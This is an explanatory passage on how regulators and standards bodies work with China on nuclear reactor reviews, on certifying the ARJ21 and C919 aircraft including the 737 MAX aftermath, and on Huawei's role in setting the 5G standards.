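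China joined the MDEP groups on the AP1000, the EPR and the Russian VVER, as well as groups on equipment manufacturers, engineering codes and digital control systems. The NNSA also exchanged inspectors with the United States and France to observe construction and commissioning. This work, a form of level 3, gave each side access to the other's evidence, but each regulator still decided whether to license its own plants.

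In 2018 China's Sanmen 1 became the first AP1000 in commercial operation and its Taishan 1 the first EPR, ahead of the plants in the United States, Finland and France. China therefore had evidence that the designers' home countries needed. Some tests are necessary only on the first reactor of a design, so the regulators discussed how far they could rely on China's results.

By then nuclear trade was getting harder. In October 2018 the United States tightened its controls on nuclear exports to China. In August 2019 it put China General Nuclear (CGN), the majority owner of Taishan, on a trade blacklist, accusing the company of seeking American technology for military use.

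These controls complicated the response to a safety problem at Taishan. Radioactive gas built up in the cooling water of the first reactor after some fuel rods were damaged. CNN reported in June 2021 that Framatome, the French company that supplied the reactor, had asked the US government for the permission it needed under the controls to use American technical help. Framatome had warned of a possible radiological threat, while the NNSA said only about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and no radiation had leaked outside. CGN shut the reactor down that July to investigate.

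The lessons still reached Europe, where France's regulator required EDF, the French utility that owns 30% of Taishan, to take account of the problem at its own EPR in Flamanville. EDF's stake gave it access to information that a regulator without such a link might have struggled to get.

The AP1000 partnership narrowed further because China had bought the right to develop the technology and then built its own versions. In 2025 Reuters reported that the US government had suspended some licenses to sell parts for Chinese nuclear plants. The 2026 report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety records a general concern among the parties that problems with international procurement could affect plant maintenance, though it does not mention this dispute. An export ban aimed at a rival's industry can therefore make a reactor harder to maintain, even when both governments want it to run safely.

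### Britain's assessment of a Chinese reactor

CGN's plan to build the HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, at Bradwell in eastern England reversed the usual direction of nuclear trade. In January 2017, Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators began a Generic Design Assessment, which examines a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site.

The regulators started with the basic safety claims, then examined the detailed arguments and evidence. They used a reactor under construction at Fangchenggang, in southern China, as a reference but did not treat the NNSA's approval of it as sufficient. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so CGN and its partner EDF had to show why further safety measures would not be worthwhile. They also changed parts of the design for Britain. The assessment was therefore a clear case of level 3.

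In February 2022, after five years of work, the regulators accepted the design but left some matters for a future operator to resolve. To build it, CGN would still have needed a site license, planning permission and a government willing to let it own a British nuclear plant.

The British government had become much less willing to accept Chinese ownership of nuclear plants. In November 2022, after years of concern about Chinese ownership of critical infrastructure, it bought CGN out of the planned Sizewell C plant, which uses the French EPR design. Nobody has started building an HPR1000 at Bradwell. The regulators' approval of the design did not resolve concerns about its owner. China's state-owned telecoms laboratories faced the same difficulty when they cited international standards to the American regulator.

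The nuclear regulators stayed in contact. Mark Foy, who headed Britain's nuclear safety regulator when it accepted the HPR1000, led the 2025 review of the NNSA. His team included regulators from the United States and Russia.

### Can a state choose its own scrutiny?

Critics of invited reviews say that a government can decide when reviewers come, what they examine and whether the public sees the result. China's record gives them some support. The 2016 team urged China to host a full review because its nuclear program was growing so quickly, but the next one took place nine years later. The follow-up team could not see the current draft of the law it was assessing. Reviewers also have a reason to soften their language, because the host can comment on a report before it is final.

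Japan's 2007 IRRS review is a more serious warning. The team judged that the Japanese regulator was effectively independent, even though it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested making its independence clearer in law. After Fukushima, a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had colluded with the industry it was supposed to oversee. The reviewers had noticed the weakness but accepted a reassuring account of how the system worked in practice.

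The usual defense of reviews that carry no penalties is that countries would not admit foreign experts who could punish them, and that regulators speak more openly to colleagues than to inspectors. China's case provides evidence for this. The NNSA told the 2010 review team that it lacked expertise, perhaps because an outside recommendation would help it get more money. The reviewers also found real faults, kept some listed as unresolved, and published the details with China's consent.

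This is a good argument for using invited reviews to help a regulator that wants to improve. It is a much weaker argument for another country to treat a review as proof of safety, because a government with something serious to hide can narrow the review's scope or decline to invite anyone.

The European Union requires its members to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least once every ten years, and to review one another on a chosen safety topic every six years. The reviewers cannot close a plant, but a member that refuses a review can be taken to the EU's court. China and the United States share no such court, and both host IRRS missions voluntarily.

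## Aircraft certification between China, the United States and Europe

A 1944 treaty obliges countries to accept each other's aircraft certificates, whereas nuclear regulators can visit one another's countries without having to accept the host's decisions. Under the treaty, a Chinese airline can fly a Chinese-built jet to another country with a Chinese certificate, but a foreign airline that wants to buy the same jet usually has to wait for its own regulator to approve the design.

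### The duty to recognize certificates

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Under the convention, every plane that flies abroad needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered. Article 33 obliges other members to recognize that certificate if the country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

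ICAO sets those minimum standards for airworthiness in Annex 8 to the convention. The annex, first adopted in 1949, describes in general terms how a plane must perform and how strong it must be, and leaves the detailed rules to each country. A country whose rules differ from an ICAO standard must notify the organization.

Article 33 works much like the border rules that admitted travelers with WHO-listed vaccines. For example, it allows Mongolia to let China's C919 land without approving the design for Mongolian airlines. The C919, a single-aisle jet made by the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (Comac), competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Air China began flying it to Ulaanbaatar on 12 August 2026, the jet's first international route, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026).

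The recognition duty makes sense only if countries apply the minimum standards, so ICAO has audited its members' aviation authorities since 1999. The auditors ask a long list of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections, and ICAO publishes the country's score. It also publishes a warning if the auditors find a serious risk that the country has failed to correct. In 2015 ICAO issued such a warning about the way Thailand licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

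ICAO's audits have more force than the IAEA's nuclear review missions, because members cannot simply decline them and other countries act on the results. But the auditors judge an authority's general ability and don't check whether it was right to approve a particular plane.

The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970. Membership gave it a say in the standards and a common framework for flights between the two blocs, but it did not lead Western regulators to approve Soviet airliners or make the Soviet government share evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO investigated, and its members agreed to amend the convention to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Soviet government had secretly recovered the flight recorders, and investigators received them only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

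### From a new design to a plane in service

A manufacturer first applies to its own country's authority for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the authority agree on the rules the design must meet, with special conditions for any feature the rules do not cover. The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets every rule and condition, through calculations, ground tests and test flights. The authority's specialists check the evidence and watch some of the tests. The authority also approves the factory, and each finished plane gets its own certificate of airworthiness.

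The C919 first flew in May 2017. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) gave it a type certificate in September 2022, and it carried its first commercial passengers in May 2023 (于, 2026, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*).

Before an airline in another country can register the plane, that country's authority normally has to validate the design, which means reviewing and accepting a design the first authority has already certified. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that authorities examine riskier products, such as those with new technology, in much more detail. Most countries with large aircraft industries have bilateral agreements that set how much of the first authority's work the second should repeat.

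The first authority's job continues after the sale. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2018), Annex 8 requires the country of design to monitor the safety of the worldwide fleet, decide when a fault needs a mandatory correction, and tell every country where the plane is registered. A country that approves a foreign airliner therefore depends on the foreign regulator for as long as the plane flies, often for decades. This is one reason regulators assess each other as well as the plane.

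### The ARJ21 shadow review

China's detailed rules were already close to American ones. Both countries put the rules for large airplanes in Part 25 of their aviation codes and those for engines in Part 33, and most other part numbers match too. So the two countries had largely reached level 2, common written requirements. American officials still did not know how well the CAAC applied its rules to a jet airliner, because Comac's ARJ21 was the first one China had developed itself for the market.

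In 2010 the FAA began a "shadow certification" of the ARJ21, a regional jet with about 90 seats that Comac now calls the C909. In this kind of review, American officials watch a foreign authority apply its own rules to a plane made in its country. They then decide whether the United States can make an agreement with that authority, but they do not approve the plane. Shortly before the review began, FlightGlobal reported that Comac could apply for American certification if the CAAC passed.

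The FAA randomly inspected 53 of more than 300 tests, according to *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015). This sample was a reasonable way to check whether the CAAC's staff worked carefully, but it could not show that the ARJ21 met every American requirement.

The tests were slow. Comac had to fly the ARJ21 through natural ice, and Wang writes that its team waited four years in China without results. The team found the right weather in Canada in 2014. China issued the type certificate on 30 December that year, after what AIN's *China Awards Type Certification of ARJ21 Regional Airliner* (2014) describes as a 12-year effort.

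The shadow review ended in early 2015, after the two regulators clashed over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to Comac believed the FAA was also delaying for political and economic reasons. Fortune (2024) noted that the ARJ21 still had no FAA certificate and only one customer outside China, the Indonesian airline TransNusa.

Politics may have slowed the review, but other factors are enough to explain why the ARJ21 never got American approval. Even a successful shadow review would only have let Comac start a separate validation. The two countries did not have procedures open to every type of Chinese aircraft until 2017. Under those procedures, each authority normally validates a design only if someone in its market wants it, and the ARJ21 had little prospect of an American buyer. The FAA did not bar Chinese designs, since it had certified the Y-12, a small Chinese propeller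 plane, in 1995.

### The 2017 US–China procedures

The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005, but they took another 12 years to agree on how to use it. The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) bases the procedures on "mutual confidence and trust". If the Chinese regulator, the CAAC, finds that a Chinese plane meets an American rule, its finding is as valid as one by the FAA. How much the importing authority checks for itself depends on the product.

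| Route | When it applies | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, many repairs and certain spare parts | Nothing, because the other authority's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | A kind of product it has handled before, with none of 15 listed safety concerns | Checks the paperwork and issues its own approval within 35 working days |
| Limited technical validation | A kind of product it has handled before, with at least one of the concerns | Reviews the areas affected, with no fixed deadline |
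| Full technical validation | The first product of its kind from the other country | Reviews the whole design, with no fixed deadline |

Acceptance is level 4, while the two technical routes are level 3. Under the same document, China and the United States can therefore accept each other's decisions on a repair but not on a new airliner.

One of the 15 safety concerns is a list of subjects on which the importing authority wants more confidence in its partner. The FAA's list, *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, signed on 30 November 2017, shows how limited the agency's trust in its Chinese counterpart was. For large airplanes, the list includes every rule on performance and handling in flight, all but seven of the rules on engine installation, and all but five of those on equipment. The FAA was most willing to rely on Chinese findings about the cabin, including seats, emergency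 exits and fire protection.

China can shorten the list by submitting evidence that American reviewers rarely find gaps in its work, and the FAA must produce evidence of persistent gaps before it adds a subject. Both kinds of evidence can accumulate only if Chinese companies apply. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* cites trade press reports that Comac has not sought an FAA certificate for the C919. Chinese jet engines have not gone through the process either. The FAA's *Validation of Civil Aviation Authority of China (CAAC) Engine & Propeller Products* still lists the differences between the two countries' turbine engine standards as "To be developed upon first application".

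Disputes under the procedures go up from project managers to the heads of aircraft certification rather than to an outside court, and each authority has the final word on what its own rules mean. Either side can withdraw with 60 days' notice, though earlier approvals would stay valid. Neither government appears to have withdrawn during the trade disputes that followed. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)* (2025) still directed American companies to the 2017 procedures.

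### How the 737 MAX damaged trust in the FAA

While the FAA was deciding how far to trust Chinese regulators, much of the world relied on the FAA. Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

Other authorities had largely accepted the FAA's judgment of the MAX. A specialist interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe* said some validations took only a few weeks. But the FAA had authorized Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful late in development without making the change clear to key FAA specialists.

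The US–China procedures commit each authority to accept the other's system of delegation, so a Chinese official who relies on an FAA finding may be relying on a finding made by someone at Boeing.

China's regulator grounded the country's 96 MAX planes on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, noting that both planes were new and had crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA still considered the MAX safe. Europe grounded the plane on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. Some observers suspected that China had a political motive, because it was in a trade war with the United States, but its decision was sound on safety grounds either way.

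| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

China set three conditions for the plane's return. Boeing's design changes had to pass a Chinese airworthiness review, pilots had to complete new training, and investigators had to reach clear conclusions about the crashes, which the design changes had to address. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set similar conditions. It insisted on approving the changes itself, and it reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS. European and Chinese officials both ran their own test flights of the modified plane before clearing it.

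China nevertheless took almost a year longer than Europe, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Poor relations with Washington may have contributed to the delay, but China's COVID-19 restrictions had also cut demand for flights, so its airlines had little reason to hurry.

The crashes also led to foreign scrutiny of the FAA. In 2019 an international panel with members from nine other aviation authorities, including EASA and the CAAC, reviewed how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls. It concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. EASA later said it would examine American designs more closely. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work.

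Within a day, China stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of one aircraft model, but it stayed in the wider agreement. Its experts also helped find out what had gone wrong at the FAA.

### The C919 in Europe

Comac has concentrated on Europe instead of the United States. European and Chinese negotiators agreed on a draft aviation safety agreement in September 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Agreement on civil aviation safety between the European Union and China*. EASA reports that the two sides signed it on 20 May 2019 and that it took effect on 1 September 2020. EASA (2020) promised that the agreement would give manufacturers in both regions a simpler way to get their products approved. It also reported that officials from EASA and the CAAC had held the first meeting of a joint board, where they adopted detailed technical procedures.

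The agreement gave Comac a route to European approval but did not make the Chinese certificate sufficient. EASA's process has four steps.

1. EASA's specialists study the design and decide which rules apply.
2. They agree with the company on how it will show that it meets each rule.
3. The company provides the evidence, including flight tests.
4. EASA settles any remaining issues and issues its certificate.

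Comac and EASA began working together in about 2021, with two especially intensive years before April 2025, according to Avioradar. HK01 reported that EASA pilots flew a C919 from Shanghai in November 2025. Early checks of how crews interact with the plane found some software problems but no hardware defects. Air Data News reported that EASA then required more flights and that its pilots and technicians established a nearly permanent presence in Shanghai.

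By July 2026 the flight tests were close to finished. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*, reports that the pilots had deliberately stalled the plane and flown other extreme maneuvers to gather data. The favorable verdict in the headline warrants some caution because it comes from unnamed sources, not EASA. The sources also said that certification was not imminent. Flight tests are part of the third step, and EASA can still ask for changes or more evidence.

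EASA has not announced a date for certification. In the latest official estimate, from April 2025, its director, Florian Guillermet, said certification should take three to six years (South China Morning Post, 2025), which would mean some time between 2028 and 2031. In November 2026, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described Western validation as a multi-year process.

### Technical and political obstacles

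Much of the delay in Europe has technical causes. The FAA says full validation should ideally run alongside the original certification, so that the second authority can raise problems before the design is settled. EASA started its joint work with Comac about four years after the C919's first flight. By then, changing the plane or repeating a test was more expensive for Comac.

EASA also has less experience with China's regulator than with the FAA. It can't learn much from the ARJ21, which it never certified, and it doesn't have decades of service records for a Comac airliner. Some of the missing evidence became available only in 2026, when the oldest C919s had their first major maintenance checks. Chen (2026) reports in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* that these checks should provide data on the plane's long-term durability. Comac can't produce such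 data faster by hiring more engineers. The MAX crashes may also have added to the delay by making regulators more careful about accepting another authority's findings.

Commercial demand has created little pressure for speed. According to Fortune, an EASA official said in 2024 that no European airline had asked the agency to hurry so that the airline could order the C919. There is no good public evidence that EASA has worked slowly to protect Airbus, although a European regulator could have that motive. EASA has sent staff to Shanghai for months, and AviTrader (2025) reported that Guillermet had "no doubt" that Comac would succeed.

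Politics has had a clearer effect on Comac's dealings with the United States. Air Data News links Comac's reluctance to seek FAA validation to strained relations between Washington and Beijing. The C919's engine, the LEAP-1C, is made by a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The US government also controls exports of the engine, and suspended them for several weeks during the 2025 trade dispute.

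The US government lifted the suspension but kept control over supply. Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026) cites a source who says Comac must seek American approval for each engine individually. In November 2026, planes without engines were waiting at Comac's Shanghai plant. Comac had delivered 44 C919s since the program began and expected to deliver only about 15 in 2026, down from an original target of 28. The engine was already flying safely on C919s in China, so better test results would not have led the US to approve the next one.

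#### Approval from one country at a time

China has also sought approval from countries that have not waited for Europe or the United States. According to AviTrader, Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos accept Chinese certification of the C909, formerly called the ARJ21. Acceptance can still involve local checks. By Wu's account, Indonesia required an evacuation demonstration and 100 hours of flights before TransNusa could use the plane. In Vietnam, a Chinese airline supplied the planes, crews and maintenance.

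On 9 November 2026, China signed a memorandum with Thailand on accepting products that the CAAC has approved, though Thai officials still make the final decision. HK01 reported that Nigeria's aviation chief said his authority is considering certifying the C919.

Chinese aircraft still need a Western certificate despite these approvals, because many regulators and airlines use one as a starting point for their own decisions. An executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said the C919 would have more opportunities once a Western regulator had certified it (Chen (2026), in *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). By November 2026, foreign airlines had introduced only the smaller C909.

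#### A new engine and a new review

China is developing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, for the C919, partly to protect itself against another American export ban. 于 reports that the engine has passed most of its tests and could receive Chinese certification in 2027 or 2028. Comac would then have to fit it to the C919 and test the plane again. Under Chinese rules, a new engine counts as a major design change, so engineers must recheck the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the engine's compatibility with the flight controls.

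A European certificate for the current C919 would not automatically cover the version with Chinese engines. EASA would have to review the change, including a new engine with little service history. By restricting engine exports, the United States has encouraged China to build a plane that Western regulators will have less evidence about.

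## Huawei and Chinese participation in 5G standards

Makers of mobile phones and networks need a common standard before they build anything, whereas a regulator can approve a foreign airliner years after its first flight. One company's phone has to work with another company's base station, the radio equipment that connects it to the network. Chinese and Western companies wrote the standard for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, together, and kept working on it after the United States restricted exports to Huawei, China's largest maker of network equipment. The standard deals mainly with compatibility and does not oblige any country to buy the equipment.

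### How 3GPP writes a standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets broad performance targets for each generation of mobile networks. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an industry partnership founded in 1998, then writes the detailed specifications. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a report by the American think tank ITIF, notes that most participants correctly expected the ITU to accept whatever 3GPP submitted for 5G.

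3GPP's seven partners are standards bodies from China, Europe, India, Japan (which has two), South Korea and the United States (3GPP, 2025). Companies join through one of these bodies, though a multinational can join through several. Huawei has taken part through both the Chinese and European bodies.

1. Members propose a new feature. They often begin with a study, which does not commit 3GPP to standardizing anything.
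2. Company delegates send written contributions to a working group. One group handles the basic radio signal, for example, and another handles security.
3. The delegates argue over the contributions and revise them until they reach consensus. If they can't, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast.
4. One of three larger technical groups approves the specification.
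5. 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases, and the seven partners turn them into their own standards. According to *6G* (2024), 4G took up Releases 8 to 14, and 5G began with Release 15.

Several rules limit the power of large companies. Each member has one vote, but a corporate group whose subsidiaries are also members can cast at most 16 votes, and no more than eight through the same partner body. Companies from one partner's territory normally cannot hold all three elected posts in a working group.

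3GPP also has a way to avoid arguments about national law. If a country's regulations require an option, the specifications must include it, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there.

3GPP's work therefore reaches level 2, common written requirements, and includes tests of whether a phone follows the specifications. Companies have a strong reason to comply even without an inspector, because a phone that departs too far from the standard won't connect.

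### Why companies wanted a single standard

In the 2G and 3G periods, many American networks used CDMA, which Qualcomm developed, while Europe required GSM. A manufacturer that wanted to sell in both markets had to design for both standards. Japan's separate standards led to advanced phones at home but badly damaged its industry's prospects abroad, according to ITIF. With one standard, a company can spread its development costs over customers worldwide, and operators can choose among more suppliers.

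Patents give companies another reason to take part. A patent is "standard-essential" if a phone cannot follow the standard without using the patented invention, and its owner can charge every phone maker. ITIF cites reported rates of up to $16.25 per phone for Qualcomm, $5 for Ericsson and $2.50 for Huawei, though the figures come from different years.

A company can therefore gain a great deal by getting its technology into the standard. But it also has a reason to compromise, since its patents earn nothing from a standard that nobody uses.

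### China's experience with separate standards

Before China became a leading participant in 3GPP, it tried to require its own standard for Wi-Fi security. In 2003 it announced that Wi-Fi devices sold in the country would have to use a Chinese protocol called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the secret encryption method through designated Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China, and the US government objected. China postponed the rule indefinitely in April 2004, and WAPI lost an international standards vote in 2006. China later required phone makers to support WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi, although most networks did not use it.

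The state-owned company Datang developed TD-SCDMA, China's 3G standard, with Siemens of Germany. The ITU accepted it as one of several 3G technologies, and 3GPP included it in its specifications, but only China used it on a large scale.

China did not issue 3G licenses until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G network opened. The government wanted to give TD-SCDMA, the Chinese standard, time to mature, and it was also reorganizing its telecoms companies. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and let two smaller rivals use foreign standards. China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from, and Apple did not offer an iPhone for China Mobile's network until January 2014.

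The money had some benefit, because Chinese engineers gained experience that they used in 4G. China's preferred version of 4G, TD-LTE, was part of the shared 3GPP standard, so manufacturers could use much of the same technology for it and the version common elsewhere. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes a wider shift in Chinese policy, from developing alternatives to Western standards toward encouraging companies to help write international ones.

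### The 2016 choice of 5G channel codes

Noise corrupts some of the bits that a phone receives by radio. A channel code adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct the errors. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G, and the main candidates were low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, polar codes and an improved version of the turbo codes used in 4G.

#### How the codes work

The American engineer Robert Gallager invented LDPC codes in the early 1960s. The sender adds bits so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If a group of four arrives as 1, 0, 1 and an unreadable bit, the unreadable bit must be 0. A real code has many overlapping groups, so a correction in one helps the receiver fix others. The receiver can check many groups at the same time, which makes LDPC codes suitable for sending large amounts of data at high speed.

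Polar codes are much newer. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish professor, published them in 2009. They combine bits so that some become easier to recover and others harder.

Suppose noise has a 50% chance of destroying each transmitted bit, and the sender wants to transmit two bits, A and B. The sender first sends a bit that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match, then sends B.

- To work out A, the receiver needs both transmissions, so it fails 75% of the time.
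- If it already knows A, it can work out B from either transmission, so it fails only 25% of the time.

Repeating the step with four bits gives failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many repetitions, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts its data in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values the receiver already knows. Polar codes work well for short messages, but the receiver has to decode the bits largely in order, which is a disadvantage with long ones.

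#### Who backed each code

Companies showed their preferences by signing written proposals. The table lists some of the main supporters for the channel that carries users' data.

| | Gothenburg, August 2016 | Lisbon, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| LDPC only | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel, MediaTek, InterDigital, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel, Lenovo |
| LDPC and turbo | Ericsson, LG, Orange, Datang | Ericsson, LG, Orange, Sony |
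| Polar, alone or with LDPC | Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone | Huawei, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom, MediaTek, InterDigital, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Datang |

Both sides had technical arguments. In Lisbon, Ericsson, Orange, LG and others warned that polar codes carried "significant risk", partly because no commercial product used them yet, according to 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). Huawei and its allies had presented simulations in which polar codes needed up to 1 decibel (about 20%) less signal power than LDPC for short blocks.

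The Lisbon meeting chose LDPC for large blocks of data but postponed the decision on small blocks and on the control channel, which carries short instructions that tell a phone when and how to send and receive. Ericsson and Nokia had wanted to keep a 4G code for the control channel, while Huawei's side claimed that polar codes could do the same job with about 30% less power.

The delegates settled both questions in Reno, Nevada, that November. WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020) describes a compromise they reached well after midnight. LDPC codes would protect all user data and polar codes would protect the control channel, so every 5G phone uses both.

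#### Did Chinese companies vote as a bloc?

IPWatchdog's *Integrity, Quality and Secure IP Rights Are Standard-Essential* (2019), an opinion article, claims that China had lined up votes for Huawei. The companies' proposals offer some support for this. ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Datang had favored other options in August, but in October they signed a proposal for polar codes alone. ZTE signed even though it had found in its own analysis that LDPC was easier to implement.

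But Taiwan's MediaTek and America's InterDigital made the same switch, and Deutsche Telekom had supported polar codes from the start. These companies can't have been following orders from Beijing. Some may have been persuaded by the results for short messages, or may have wanted good relations with Huawei as a supplier or customer.

Lenovo, a Chinese computer and phone maker, is the best-known exception. It supported LDPC in Lisbon, then polar codes for the control channel in Reno. TechNode (2018) reports that a post about Lenovo's earlier position spread online in May 2018, and many Chinese readers accused the company of disloyalty. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded that Chinese companies "should be united". A Lenovo vice president argued that such debates were mainly about technology and company interests, according to China Policy's *global 5G standards*.

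Defense One (2021) relays a claim that Lenovo's representative changed the vote after the backlash. That can't be right, because 3GPP had made its decision 18 months before the backlash. The episode is better evidence of pressure on Chinese companies in later votes than of what happened in 2016.

Even if Chinese members had voted as a bloc, their power would have been limited. CircleID (2018) quotes a Chinese trade publication that put their share of the votes at just over 23%. They would need 71% to pass a proposal and a little over 29% to block one. Because abstentions don't count, the bloc could still block a proposal if all its members voted together and fewer than about 73% of the other members took part.

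The compromise has also lasted. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) takes LDPC and polar codes as the starting point for 6G. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that politics forced a plainly unsuitable technology into 5G, although engineers might keep a merely mediocre code to avoid redesigning their chips.

### Measuring Chinese influence

Huawei sent 3GPP more 5G contributions than any other company. ITIF gives 2019 figures from IPlytics, a patent-data firm.

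| | Contributions | Share approved | Approved contributions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 19,473 | 30% | about 5,840 |
| Ericsson | 15,072 | 34% | about 5,120 |

Huawei thus had about 14% more approved contributions than Ericsson despite its lower success rate. But a contribution may be anything from a small correction to a major invention, and several companies often work on the same text. Some analysts also suspect Chinese companies of submitting extra documents and patents to improve their reputation. In a rough patent search, ABI Research found that Huawei held about 23% of granted polar-code patents, while ownership of LDPC patents was spread more evenly. A patent count doesn't show which patents a phone maker must pay for.

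In the 3GPP groups that deal with services and overall system design, companies with a Chinese parent held more chairs than companies with an American parent between 2011 and 2021 (11 to five), but fewer vice chairs (26 to 50). The two posts are not equivalent, because a chair can influence the agenda and decide when to call a vote, though chairs are supposed to be impartial.

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* found that Chinese people made up a smaller share of 3GPP's working group chairs than of its meeting attendees. Huawei had the most attendees of any company and, like other large companies, held a disproportionately large share of chairs. Huawei may gain more chairs over time, since experience at meetings is the best predictor of becoming one.

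These figures, which are several years old, suggest that Huawei had a great deal of influence by 2021 but did not control 3GPP. Its share of the telecoms equipment market, which ITIF puts at 31%, would have given it a large role in almost any industry-led system.

### Export controls and the standards exemption

US-China relations worsened while 3GPP was still completing the 5G standards. In April 2019, *Souring US-China Relations Could Cast Shadow Over 5G Standards-Setting Process* (Dano, 2019) reported that AT&T, Sprint and FirstNet, the American emergency-services network, had missed a 3GPP meeting in Shenzhen without giving a reason.

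On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a license to send it American goods, software or technology. Explaining a technical idea to a foreign engineer can count as an export. Published information is generally exempt, and 3GPP publishes its documents, but American companies were unsure whether they could share unpublished drafts or hold private discussions. A delegate who tried to win Huawei's support for an American proposal might have broken the law.

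The department responded within a week with a temporary license that covered work on 5G standards. It then replaced the license with a series of broader rules.

| Date | What the rule allowed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Release of some low-level technology and software to Huawei in a recognized standards organization |
| September 2022 | Release to many other listed companies too, including some encryption technology, if participants intended to publish the standard |
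| July 2024 | Release to any company on the Entity List for work on a published standard |

The department had to keep widening the exemption because the 2020 rule left too much doubt. Other listed companies also attended standards meetings, and American delegates could not always tell whom other attendees worked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the department's export-control office, acknowledged that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in some standards bodies. Organizers had also begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

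Between the 2020 and 2024 rules, the US government added more than 400 entities to the list under provisions that the exemption didn't cover. The 2024 rule extended the exemption to all listed parties (Hogan Lovells, 2024). The bureau concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater security risk than sharing a limited amount of low-level technology.

American companies wanted fewer restrictions, so they had an interest in describing the damage from controls on Huawei as serious. ITIF's count of leadership posts in 3GPP's system groups shows no collapse in American representation by 2021. But a company can keep its posts and still say less in technical discussions. Officials who favored tough controls also had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

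3GPP itself stayed open to Chinese companies. In 2021 a regional head of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, told Che that 3GPP had not excluded any of them and that a geographic split in 5G was unlikely.

### Sharing a standard without buying the equipment

The United States, Britain and several other countries have excluded Huawei equipment from their 5G networks or ordered operators to remove it. None of them had to leave 3GPP. Even on an American network with no Huawei equipment, a phone still uses polar codes, and Huawei can still seek royalties from the phone's maker.

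Changing suppliers is expensive. *US Officials Want Allied Control Over 6G* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the United States has spent more than $5 billion compensating small operators for removing Chinese equipment, and that industry groups estimate the cost for the European Union at about $40 billion. But the common standard limits the expense, because an operator can install Ericsson or Nokia base stations without asking its customers to replace their phones.

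Compatibility also required less trust than the approval of a medicine or an aircraft, because nobody had to accept a Chinese authority's judgment and a company could test a proposed code in its own laboratory. But even when both sides have checked a specification, that doesn't prove the software in a particular Huawei base station is secure.

### Is 6G splitting?

The ITU's working group completed the minimum performance requirements for 6G in February 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *ZTE outlines 6G strategy and unveils GigaMIMO* (2026). In *The 6G race will define the next digital order* (2026), Fägersten expects the first specifications by 2028 and networks around 2030.

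Chinese and American companies are still working together in 3GPP. An Apple delegate moderated its discussion of 6G control-channel codes in August 2025 (*FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding*, 2025), and a ZTE delegate moderated the channel-coding discussion in February 2026.

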